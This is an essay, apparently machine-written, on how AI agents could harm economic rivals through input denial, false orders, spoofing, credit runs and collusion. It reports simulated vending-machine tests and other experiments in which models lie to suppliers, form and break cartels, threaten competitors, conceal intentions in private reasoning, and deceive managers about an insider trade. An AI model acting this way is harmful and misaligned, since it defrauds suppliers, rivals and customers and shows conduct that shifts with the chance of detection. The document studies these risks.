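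In the model, raising rivals' costs can make them richer. If customers barely react to prices and the rivals' marginal costs rise by more than their average costs, the price can rise by more than the average cost. This needn't matter to a firm that only wants profit, but an AI trying to drain its rival would have paid to help it. The model also leaves out how rivals might respond, such as by finding another supplier.

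### What denial costs

This example shows who pays when an AI buys an input only to keep it from others. Suppose a market supplies 100 units at a price of 1. A rival uses 20 of them and bystanders use 80. The short-run elasticity is 0.2 for supply and 0.5 for demand from the rival and bystanders. The AI, called A, then enters the market and buys 30 units.

With straight supply and demand curves, a price rise of *r* adds 20*r* units of output and cuts other buyers' purchases by 50*r* units. These must total 30, so *r* = 30/70, or about 43%. If supply has time to adjust and its elasticity rises to 2, the extra output is 200*r*, and the price rises by only 30/250, or 12%.

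| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Supply elasticity | 0.2 | 2 |
| Price rise | 43% | 12% |
| What A pays for 30 units | 43 | 34 |
| Rival's loss, at most | 9 | 2 |
| Bystanders' loss, at most | 34 | 10 |

In the short run, A spends 43 to cost its rival 9, and the bystanders lose nearly four times as much as the rival. These losses are upper limits because buyers can avoid part of the price increase by using less. Most of the money goes to the suppliers, who have a strong incentive to expand. A has to keep buying to keep the price up, and its spending has less effect each year.

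A can recover part of its loss by selling the 30 units later. If it sells them all at once and supply has not changed, the price falls 43% below its old level. A gets back 17, which leaves it with a total loss of about 26, still three times its rival's. On these numbers, A hurts the rival more than itself only if the rival uses more than 60% of the input. Denial therefore works best on an input that the rival needs and hardly anyone else uses.

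These calculations assume that the rival can always buy at the market price. If contracts tie up the entire supply, the rival may not be able to buy at any price, and it then loses whatever the missing units would have earned. A developer that can't train its next model because of one missing part could lose far more than the part's market price.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. A new chip factory takes roughly two to four years to build and equip. The substitutes are older chips, which need more power for the same work, and chips from other designers, many of whom use the same factories.

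Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent much of it out, so ownership does not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes separate estimates of use, launched in September 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the leading AI developers did not use most of the world's AI computing power. A developer that lost one source of chips could therefore still outbid a less eager buyer for another.

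Epoch AI expects that the top developers could hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend on how fast the world makes chips. At that point, one developer could expand quickly only by taking chips that another wanted. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own computing hardware, which would make it harder for a cloud company to cut them off.

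For now, hoarding chips is a poor investment because computing capacity is growing so quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, another Epoch AI estimate from October 2026, implies that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, a hoard that is 10% of it today will be 4% in a year and 1.6% in two. To keep its share, the hoarder would have to keep buying in a market where spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year. Few buyers could afford that, whether an AI was acting for a firm or for itself.

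Governments can deny rivals chips much more cheaply by forbidding their own companies to sell them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands has kept ASML from shipping its most advanced machines there. Shortly before the American rules came out, national security adviser Jake Sullivan argued for keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The controls are therefore economic conflict between states, though they also target the AI that Chinese companies could build.

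An export ban distributes losses differently from a corner. If a government in the worked example forbids sales to the rival instead of buying 30 units, demand falls by 20 units and the price drops by a third. The bystanders gain, while the sellers' revenue falls from 100 to about 62. Sellers therefore have a strong motive to lobby against the ban or get around it. In April 2025, the US government began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. The government relaxed the restriction a few months later. In a severe shortage, a ban costs sellers less because other customers will buy the chips.

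The controls have hurt Chinese developers without stopping them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But Chinese companies have rented chips abroad, obtained some through smugglers and bought others from Huawei. Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect but are harder to evade, because each machine is enormous and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running.

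### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory is the best recent example of AI buyers taking an input away from other buyers. Computers mainly use DRAM for working memory and NAND for storage, and AI chips need a fast, stacked form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate DRAM supply. ITdaily's *Memory shortage to make smartphones and PCs more expensive until 2027* describes how they have been moving capacity from consumer memory to AI and server memory.

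By December 2025, demand from AI data centres had outgrown the supply of DRAM, causing a shortage that IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) called unprecedented. Memory then made up as much as 20% of the cost of a smartphone, and the report's pessimistic forecast was that the phone market might shrink by 5.2% in 2026. In February, the market-research firm IDC (2026) forecast a 12.9% fall instead, followed by slight growth in 2027. It expected some relief from new factories and smaller Chinese suppliers, but no return to 2025 prices.

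The memory shortage worsened over the summer as delivery times lengthened and suppliers held firm on price, according to Han's *Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026* (2026). Killian's *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* (2026) reported that by July memory accounted for up to 64% of the cost of cheaper phones. In August 2026, IDC put the rise in memory costs at more than 300% in a year. Sales of phones under $100 had fallen by almost 60% in the second quarter. In the third quarter, total phone shipments fell 22% to 255.3 million, a record drop, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

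IDC's forecast of early December 2026 is even bleaker. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take up about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). The agreements run for several years, according to *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the same forecast.

| IDC forecast, December 2026 | 2026 | 2027 |
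|---|---|---|
| Smartphone shipments | 1.09 billion (down 14.0%) | 953 million (down 12.6%) |
| Average smartphone price | up 28.7% | up 16.5%, to $682 |
| PC shipments | 255 million (down 13.9%) | 227 million (down 11.2%) |

The poorest buyers lose most. Manufacturers sold 533 million phones for less than $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to sell about 180 million in 2027, down from its earlier forecast of 285 million. Android phones account for about 90% of the units lost between 2026 and 2027, while Apple's shipments fall by only 2.8%. Part of the 28.7% rise in the average price comes from cheap models disappearing, so the same phone has not become that much more expensive.

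IDC doesn't expect the memory shortage to ease before the second half of 2028, and new capacity will probably go to AI and servers first. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that analysts don't expect PC sales to rebound even if AI demand cools. By August, Apple and Samsung's phone business were reportedly considering memory from Chinese suppliers as a substitute (Liang, 2026, *Memory shortages squeeze smartphone shipments*).

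AI companies probably didn't, on the whole, buy memory to keep it from others. An AI server is useless without memory, and customers pay for what the servers do, so most of these purchases would be worth making even if no competitor went short. In June 2026 IDC named AI demand as the main cause of the shortage and said the big producers were also practising "deliberate supply discipline", putting profits ahead of volume. That discipline hurts phone makers too, but its purpose is to keep prices high.

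The long-term agreements are more ambiguous. In October 2025 OpenAI announced preliminary deals with Samsung and SK Hynix, with a target of as many as 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, a large part of world output. As with the chip reserves and power contracts discussed earlier, outsiders can't tell whether the company is securing its own supply or trying to keep memory from rivals unless they know how much it needs. Evidence of large unused stocks, or of contracts that forbade sales to named competitors, would make the case that it is trying to deny rivals memory much stronger.

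The motive makes no difference to phone buyers, who are the bystanders in the worked example and fared worse than it predicts. In that example, a buyer who takes just over a quarter of supply raises the price by 43%. In the memory market, buyers have taken about half of capacity and costs have more than quadrupled, which suggests that supply and demand respond even less to price than the example assumes. An AI that did want to corner memory would now need to add much less to existing demand than in 2024, but it would have to outbid the richest companies in the world.

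### Electricity and grid connections

Pirrong explains that nobody can run a classic corner in electricity because it can't be stored like wheat or copper. An owner of power stations can still push the price up by declaring a plant out of order at the right moment. A buyer can't do this and would have to secure future supply by contract.

Grid connections are easier to hoard. Utilities and grid operators usually allocate them through a queue, and a place in it keeps its value even if the holder does nothing. In the United States, power plants that opened in recent years had typically applied for a connection about five years earlier. Makers of large gas turbines have years of orders to fill, so a data centre that wants to generate its own power may also have to wait. An AI company could apply for far more connections than it needed, or reserve turbines it never meant to install.

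Holding grid connections idle would mostly hinder rivals locally. A developer shut out of Virginia can build in Texas or Norway, since a model can be trained almost anywhere with enough power and a fast data link. It can also use smaller generators, or solar panels and batteries. A delay of a year or two could still matter in a close race, and households on the same grid might pay more in the meantime. Utilities have begun to ask large customers for deposits and minimum payments, which makes the tactic more expensive.

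### Rare earths and other minerals

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, hard drives and factory machinery. China refines about nine tenths of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which some specialised chips require. A new mine often takes more than ten years to open. Manufacturers can redesign motors to use weaker magnets or less of the scarcest metals, but the motors are usually larger or less efficient. No private buyer has comparable control over supply, so an AI could use China's control only by acting for the Chinese government or influencing it.

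In September 2010, after a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands, rare-earth shipments to Japan largely stopped for about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the trawler's captain days after reports of the stoppage appeared, so it is hard to tell how much the stoppage influenced that decision. China had also cut its export quotas that year, and rare-earth prices rose severalfold by the middle of 2011.

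Prices had lost most of that increase by the end of 2012. Factories used less, smugglers moved metal out of China, and Japan put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian producer. This follows the worked example, in which denial loses its effect as supply grows. But the fall in prices also ruined some of the new suppliers, including Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine and went bankrupt in 2015. China continued to dominate refining.

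China's next cut-off, in April 2025, achieved more. In response to American tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By May its magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had to halt a factory in Chicago for a week. In the talks that followed, China promised to speed up licences, and the United States lifted its recent restrictions on exports of chip-design software and ethane to China. When Beijing announced much wider controls that October, the two governments agreed within weeks to suspend them and some of the latest American restrictions for a year.

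The threat worked because magnets are a small part of a car's cost and the car can't be finished without them. It also gave the United States a reason to pay for supply that the market had failed to sustain. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which now runs Molycorp's old mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. If China floods the market again and the price falls below that minimum, the American government will pay the company the difference.

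## Manipulating prices, suppliers and credit

Lying to a supplier, frightening a lender or breaking a truce can cost almost nothing, whereas buying up an input to keep it from a rival is expensive. Experimenters have seen AI agents lie to suppliers and break truces, mostly in simulated markets where each agent works for an owner and is told to make money. An AI with its own goals could use the same methods, though these experiments don't test that case.

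### False quotes and false orders

A false quote is an invented price that a buyer uses to bargain. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests how AI agents run businesses, had several models run a simulated vending machine. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. The model asked that supplier for a price of $1.00 and failed to get it. It then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched the false price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

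Models also sometimes recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

False quotes like these lower the buyer's costs, which helps it last longer in a price war. They are not economic conflict as defined earlier, because the buyer would benefit from the saving even without competitors. An AI can also lie to a rival, at no cost to itself. If it recommends a supplier that charges 30 cents too much per can, and the rival buys 1,000 cans a month, the rival loses $300 a month.

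A false order is one that the buyer intends to cancel. Suppose a supplier can make 1,000 units a month at $10 each. An AI orders 800, the supplier turns the rival away, and the AI cancels just before delivery. If the AI forfeits a 10% deposit, it loses $800, while a rival that would have earned $3 on each of those 800 units loses $2,400. This ratio is much better for the AI than in the earlier worked example, where it bought the goods and spent 43 to cost its rival 9. The trick probably won't work twice on the same supplier, which can ask for a bigger deposit or refuse the order.

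On financial exchanges, the equivalent is spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader plans to cancel before anyone accepts them. Suppose a share trades at $10.00 and a trader who wants to buy 10,000 cheaply offers 100,000 for sale at $10.02. Other traders expect heavy selling and lower their prices to $9.97. The trader buys 10,000 shares, cancels the large order and is $300 better off once the price recovers. Congress explicitly banned spoofing in 2010. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to having spoofed the market on the day of that year's "flash crash", when American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Economists disagree about how much Sarao's orders contributed to the crash.

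Spoofing takes money from whoever trades at the false price, so an AI could use it against a rival whose trading programs read the order book. Spoofing could do more damage to a rival that had borrowed against its shares, because the lender might demand more collateral if the price fell far enough, even for a few minutes.

### Making a rival dependent

An AI can sell its rival something the rival needs, wait until the rival has no other source, and then set conditions. Suppose the AI charges $1.30 a can while other wholesalers charge $1.50, so the rival drops its other suppliers. If the rival earns $30 a day and would need ten days to find a new supplier, it could lose $300 if the AI stopped deliveries. The AI can therefore demand almost $300 worth of concessions, such as a promise not to undercut its prices.

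This is economic coercion. The supplier also sees how much its rival orders and how promptly the rival pays, so it learns about reserves the rival would want to hide in a war of attrition. It can then stop deliveries when the rival has the least cash. The rival's best protection is a second supplier, even a slightly more expensive one. If switching takes one day instead of ten, the threat is worth only $30.

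### Undermining a rival's credit

In Sacramento, a cable monopoly cut prices until its competitor's owners stopped investing. An AI could avoid a price war by influencing its rival's lenders directly. Rivals that use short-term loans to pay for long-lived equipment are the most vulnerable to this.

Suppose a rival AI's company owes $1 million to each of 60 lenders, who can ask for their money back at any time. The company has $10 million in cash and hardware worth $90 million in use, but the hardware would fetch only a third as much in a rushed sale. If 30 lenders ask for repayment, the company spends its cash and sells $60 million worth of hardware for $20 million. It then has $30 million worth of hardware to cover the $30 million it owes the other lenders. Repaying a 31st lender would leave it with $27 million worth of hardware and $29 million of debt, making it insolvent.

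A lender who expects more than half of the others to withdraw their money should withdraw first. If enough lenders expect the company to fail, it fails, even though it could have paid them all had they waited. As in a bank run, a rumour can do harm without being true or even widely believed, because each lender only has to think that the others might act on it. At Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, in a single day.

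A forged document can move investors quickly. In August 2000, a former employee of a press-release service falsely announced that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of network equipment, had resigned and that the company was restating its profits. Emulex lost more than half its market value, over $2 billion, within minutes. The shares recovered the same day once the company denied the story, but a lender that had called in a loan might not have reversed its decision so easily.

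An AI could write each lender a different, well-researched warning. If the lenders relied on copies of the same model to judge such warnings, a forgery that fooled one copy would probably fool the others. But those lenders could check a claim with the borrower in seconds, which investors in 2000 could not do.

The AI could also attack without lying, by becoming a lender. If it has lent the company $31 million and demands repayment at once, it gets all its money back and leaves the company insolvent. The other 29 lenders and the owners bear the loss. A rival that expects this can borrow for five years at a time, keep more cash or refuse loans from anyone it can't identify. All three are expensive, so the threat raises the rival's costs even if nobody carries it out.

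### When collusion lasts

Collusion makes rivals richer at their customers' expense, but an AI can also use it to harm a rival. Two AIs can collude against a third, or one can propose a truce that it plans to break.

Suppose two AIs sell the same drink from neighbouring vending machines. Each pays $1.50 a can. Customers buy 100 cans a day from whichever machine is cheaper and divide evenly if the prices match. If both charge $2.15, each earns 50 × $0.65 = $32.50 a day. If one cuts its price to $2.14, it earns 100 × $0.64 = $64 and the other earns nothing. Assume the undercut AI finds out the next day and never cooperates again, and that competition then brings the price down to $1.60, which leaves each with $5 a day.

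Call the collusive profit *K*, the profit from cheating *D* and the competitive profit *N*. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar earned one period later, allowing for the chance that the market will have disappeared. A seller that keeps the agreement earns *K* in every period, which is worth *K*/(1 − δ). One that cheats earns *D* once and *N* from then on, which is worth *D* + δ*N*/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

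δ ≥ (*D* − *K*) / (*D* − *N*).

In the example, the threshold is (64 − 32.50)/(64 − 5), or about 0.53, so a seller that values tomorrow's dollar at more than 53 cents should keep the agreement. The threshold rises to 0.70 with three machines and 0.91 with ten, because each seller's share of the collusive profit shrinks while the reward for cheating stays the same. Slow detection also makes collusion harder to sustain. If the victim takes *k* periods to notice, δ to the power *k* must be at least the threshold. With two machines and a week's delay, the daily discount factor must therefore be at least 0.91.

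Hardly anyone discounts future profits by as much as 9% a day, so agreements between a few sellers who watch each other's prices ought to hold. But a known final date can still destroy them. Nobody can punish a seller for cheating on the last day, so they all cheat then. As in the contest between two AIs that know each other's reserves, the same reasoning then applies to the day before, and so on back to the first day.

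Hostility between sellers also undermines collusion. The standard condition assumes that each seller cares only about its own profit. Suppose instead that an AI counts every dollar its rival earns as a loss of 50 cents. Collusion is then worth $16.25 a day to it, competition $2.50 and cheating still $64, so the patience threshold for collusion rises from 0.53 to 0.78. If it counts the rival's dollar as a full dollar lost, the threshold is 1 and no amount of patience is enough. Two AIs with completely opposed goals therefore have no reason to collude with each other, though either might pretend to.

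A sham truce is a false offer to end a price war. Suppose the two machines are already in a price war at $1.60. One AI proposes a return to $2.15, waits for the other to raise its price and then charges $2.14. Until the victim notices, the cheat makes $59 a day more than before, while the victim loses only the $5 a day it was earning. The sham truce therefore adds more to the cheat's reserves than it takes from the victim's, which still matters if the price war resumes.

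### The vending machine experiments

Vending-Bench Arena is the most detailed test of these tactics between directly competing AI agents. It extends the single-player simulation in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Each agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to run a vending machine, which costs $2 a day. It finds suppliers online, bargains by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the terms, and reliable ones can go out of business. A single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent is told that only its final bank balance counts.

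In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay one another, but each gets its own score. In the July 2026 run, the agents knew that their competitors were AIs but saw them only under human pseudonyms, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. They could report misconduct to a management address, but reports led only to an automatic reply.

Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel in an early 2026 run against Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In an email quoted by Inc., it proposed to one competitor that they charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and mentioned that another competitor was already coordinating. The price of water rose to $3. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied it several simulated months later. It sold KitKats and Snickers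 at a considerable markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers. According to Claude World, it told one supplier that it was a loyal customer and ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it had been buying from others. The supplier cut its price by 40% in response, and Opus 4.6 placed only one more order with them.

Opus 4.8, released in May, behaved better but earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception or use of supply leverage that earlier Claude models had shown, but the model still fixed prices. After agreeing to one scheme, it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened sellers who cut their prices, pointing out in one message that it and its partner had much larger reserves and that "Eastport would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". Here, two colluding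 sellers used the long-purse argument from the economics of price wars to discipline a third.

Opus 4.8 performed poorly mainly because of bad purchases and low stock, and its politeness had little to do with it. It wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless upgrade. It also often left its machine nearly empty. When it declined to collude, it was usually because it might be penalized in the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give ethical reasons.

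In June, Claude Fable 5 tried to make a competitor dependent on it, planning to turn him into a wholesale customer. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes its reasoning: "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of the proposals, GPT-5.5 accepted none, and Fable 5 finished behind both. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

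Part of the difference could come from Fable 5 being more talkative, since it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than double that of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it under the name of market stabilisation. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended more on how easy an act was to detect than on how much harm it did.

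The July run set Claude Opus 5 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15, and then charged $2.14. As in the example of the two machines, the cheat gives up a cent per can to take nearly the whole market. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and matched its price cut. Sol then asked management to punish Opus 5. Opus 5 suggested that each agent stock different products, and turned down another price floor because it might break American antitrust law.

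Later, Opus 5 offered a truce while planning in its private reasoning to keep undercutting on the highest-margin products, according to TechFeed. When it abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3, it said nothing for a week, and K3 kept its prices up while both competitors undercut it. Opus 5 also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that, across all the runs, Opus 5 broke eleven truces, Sol two and K3 one.

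Sol won the July Arena with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and K3 with about $3,200. Sol won even though it paid $655 in refunds over six runs, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. TechRepublic gives $11,182 as Opus 5's result in the competitive simulation, but Andon Labs lists that figure as Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone.

In September, Andon Labs ran four Arena games between GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol won three of them. None of the agents colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, but Opus 5.5 considered the idea about thirty times and rejected it each time.

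| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Arena run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | July |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | July |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | September |

Every model in the table earned less with competitors nearby, from 12% less for Opus 5.5 to 37% less for Opus 5. These drops don't measure what the dirty tricks cost, because machines at one location would share customers even if all the agents were honest.

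Collusion ended in September, but all three models still deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught doing this, and it also kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 also lied to competitors and recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Conduct changes a lot from one model to the next, even when they come from the same developer. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.6 organised cartels, Opus 4.8 mostly joined them, Fable 5 and Opus 5 organised them again, and Opus 5.5 refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused to collude and quoted real prices, while GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor and broke it. These changes look more like the effect of each model's training than a steady consequence of greater ability, though Andon Labs can't observe the training. Deceit isn't necessary for success, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and averaged $15,515,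 the highest of any model running a machine alone.

A developer's own tests may not predict this conduct. Anthropic reported at release that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. TechFeed notes that the Arena, unlike standard audits, combines a profit motive, competitors and weak supervision.

### Controlled experiments on collusion

Too much changes at once in the Arena to show why a cartel forms or breaks, but in simpler markets experimenters can change one thing at a time. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied programs that began with no knowledge of the market and learned prices by trial and error. Two such programs, which could not communicate, earned about 85% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. The figure fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four,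 which fits the rise in the threshold as sellers are added.

The programs also learned to punish price cuts. When the experimenters made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then raised their prices back to the earlier level over several rounds. This punishment is milder than the permanent price war in the formula, but it also deters price cuts. But the programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would be far too slow for most real markets.

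Language models need much less practice to arrive at prices above the competitive level. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The instructions did not mention collusion and the agents could not communicate, but they soon charged more than competitive prices. Agents reminded that lower prices usually sell more units charged less than agents told to avoid undermining profit, although both groups stayed above the competitive level.

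Other experiments use a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make. Two competing firms make 30 units each, the price is 40 and each earns 900. If they collude, they make 22.5 each, the price rises to 55 and each earns 1,012.50. A firm that cheats by making 33.75 units earns about 1,139. Collusion can therefore last only if the discount factor is at least (1,139 − 1,012.50)/(1,139 − 900), or 0.53, almost the same as for the two vending machines.

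In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues put firms run by language models in a Cournot market, using six combinations of models, some from different developers. They tested three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. With no rules against collusion, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the firms' instructions made no reliable difference. When a separate program watched for signs of coordination and imposed preset penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. The result suggests that a model under pressure to earn money responds more to a likely punishment than to a prohibition, much as Opus 4.8 did in its reasoning in the vending simulation.

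Collusion is also weaker when the sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that identical language-model agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one agent was more patient than the other, and to 7% when one had more market data. Adding more sellers broke up collusion, and so did pairing a language model with a simpler learning program. The effect of patience follows from the formula, because an agreement lasts only if the least patient seller has a reason to keep it.

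By contrast, a difference in size between the models made collusion more stable, because the smaller model tended to follow the larger one's prices. Rival AIs from different developers would probably differ in patience and data as well as size, so these results give some reason to expect them to collude less than copies of one model would.

Competition between AI sellers can be unhealthy even when they don't collude. In Agent Bazaar, a simulated marketplace from May 2026, AI sellers undercut one another until they were selling below cost. A seller that meant to exhaust its competitors would set similar prices, so an observer couldn't infer a hostile plan from low prices alone.

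Trading programs can collude in financial markets as well. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated informed speculators as programs that learn by trial and error. The programs traded less aggressively than competition would require and shared the higher profits. In some markets they did this by punishing any program that traded too much. In others, they permanently gave up aggressive trading after a few bad outcomes, which produced the same result without any strategy. In both cases, prices reflected less information and other investors paid more to trade.

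In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) tested GPT-4 as a stock trader. The model managed a portfolio for a struggling firm and received a tip about an unannounced merger. It had learned that its managers disapproved of insider trading, but it often bought the shares anyway and gave the managers a different reason for the trade.

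### From simulations to real markets

The Arena's instructions encourage ruthlessness by telling an agent that it will be judged on its bank balance alone and setting no limits on how it treats competitors or suppliers. An owner could easily add limits. TechRepublic mentions a separate test in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. This seems to conflict with the Cournot experiment, where a written ban achieved little. The results may differ because an agent can recognise and avoid coercion, while collusion can develop from a series of reasonable-looking decisions about output.

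The instructions also affect how hostile the agents are. TechRepublic describes the aim as making more money than the other models, but Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance. An agent trying only to build a large balance can gain from a lasting cartel, even if its competitors prosper too, while one trying to finish first has a reason to harm them. The Arena is therefore better evidence about AIs that act for profit-seeking owners than about AIs with incompatible goals, which should collude less and cheat more.

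Unlike real markets, the Arena had no courts or regulators, only a mailbox that nobody read. American law punishes competitors who agree on prices, and Opus 4.6's emails would have been strong evidence of such an agreement. But the programs in the simpler experiments raised prices without communicating, and American courts generally don't treat that as an illegal agreement. An AI trying to avoid detection would therefore have reason to stop sending emails and coordinate without communicating. The penalties in the Cournot experiment worked because the program that imposed them reacted to the pattern of output and didn't need proof of an agreement.

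Most of the experiments have two to four sellers, and collusion is easier when there are so few. The markets for DRAM and advanced AI chips have about as few sellers, so the experiments may apply better to the supply of AI hardware than to ordinary retail trade, where there are often many more sellers.

Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that pricing software can weaken competition outside the laboratory. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how they set prices. Margins did not rise at adopting stations with no local competitor, and in markets with two stations they rose only if both had adopted the software. This pattern is hard to explain by better demand prediction alone, since that would have raised margins at lone stations too.

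The agents' awareness of being in a simulation is harder to allow for. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, pointed out that a test might show how an agent would treat a real customer, or only how it acts when it thinks that nobody can get hurt. Awareness can also make an agent behave better, since Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it expected the simulation to penalise it.

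Tests with real money avoid some of this doubt, and they have mostly shown incompetence. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents each got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. An agent running Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it switched to invoices and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. The testers cancelled the invoices immediately. Most of the agents were asleep for most of the experiment, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row.

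Stricter rules led to less harmful failures. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, agents had to devise and run their own real-world businesses. One sold funeral programmes with same-day delivery, made two sales and lost $503. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, under rules that banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, largely because it spent so little. An agent that can't yet find customers is in no position to bankrupt a competitor, but it could still harm one with false orders or forged warnings to lenders, which don't require a profitable business.

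## Outgrowing a rival

An AI can gain dominance without taking anything from its rival. If it grows fast enough for long enough, the rival's output becomes too small to matter, even if it is still rising. This requires special conditions, because in an economy like today's a lead does not widen by itself. The two most detailed treatments, by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND, are about countries or blocs of countries that use AI.

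### Why accelerating growth widens a lead

Two economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same shares of their total output, however long they grow. Suppose one produces 2 units a year and the other produces 1, and both grow by 3% a year. After a century they produce about 38 and 19, so the leader still makes two thirds of the total.

The result is different if an economy grows faster as it gets bigger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Davidson, uses this equation:

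*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is initial output, *t* is time in years, and *k* is the constant that relates growth to size. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. With *k* = 0.1, the larger economy in the example initially grows at 20% a year and the smaller one at 10%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
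|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
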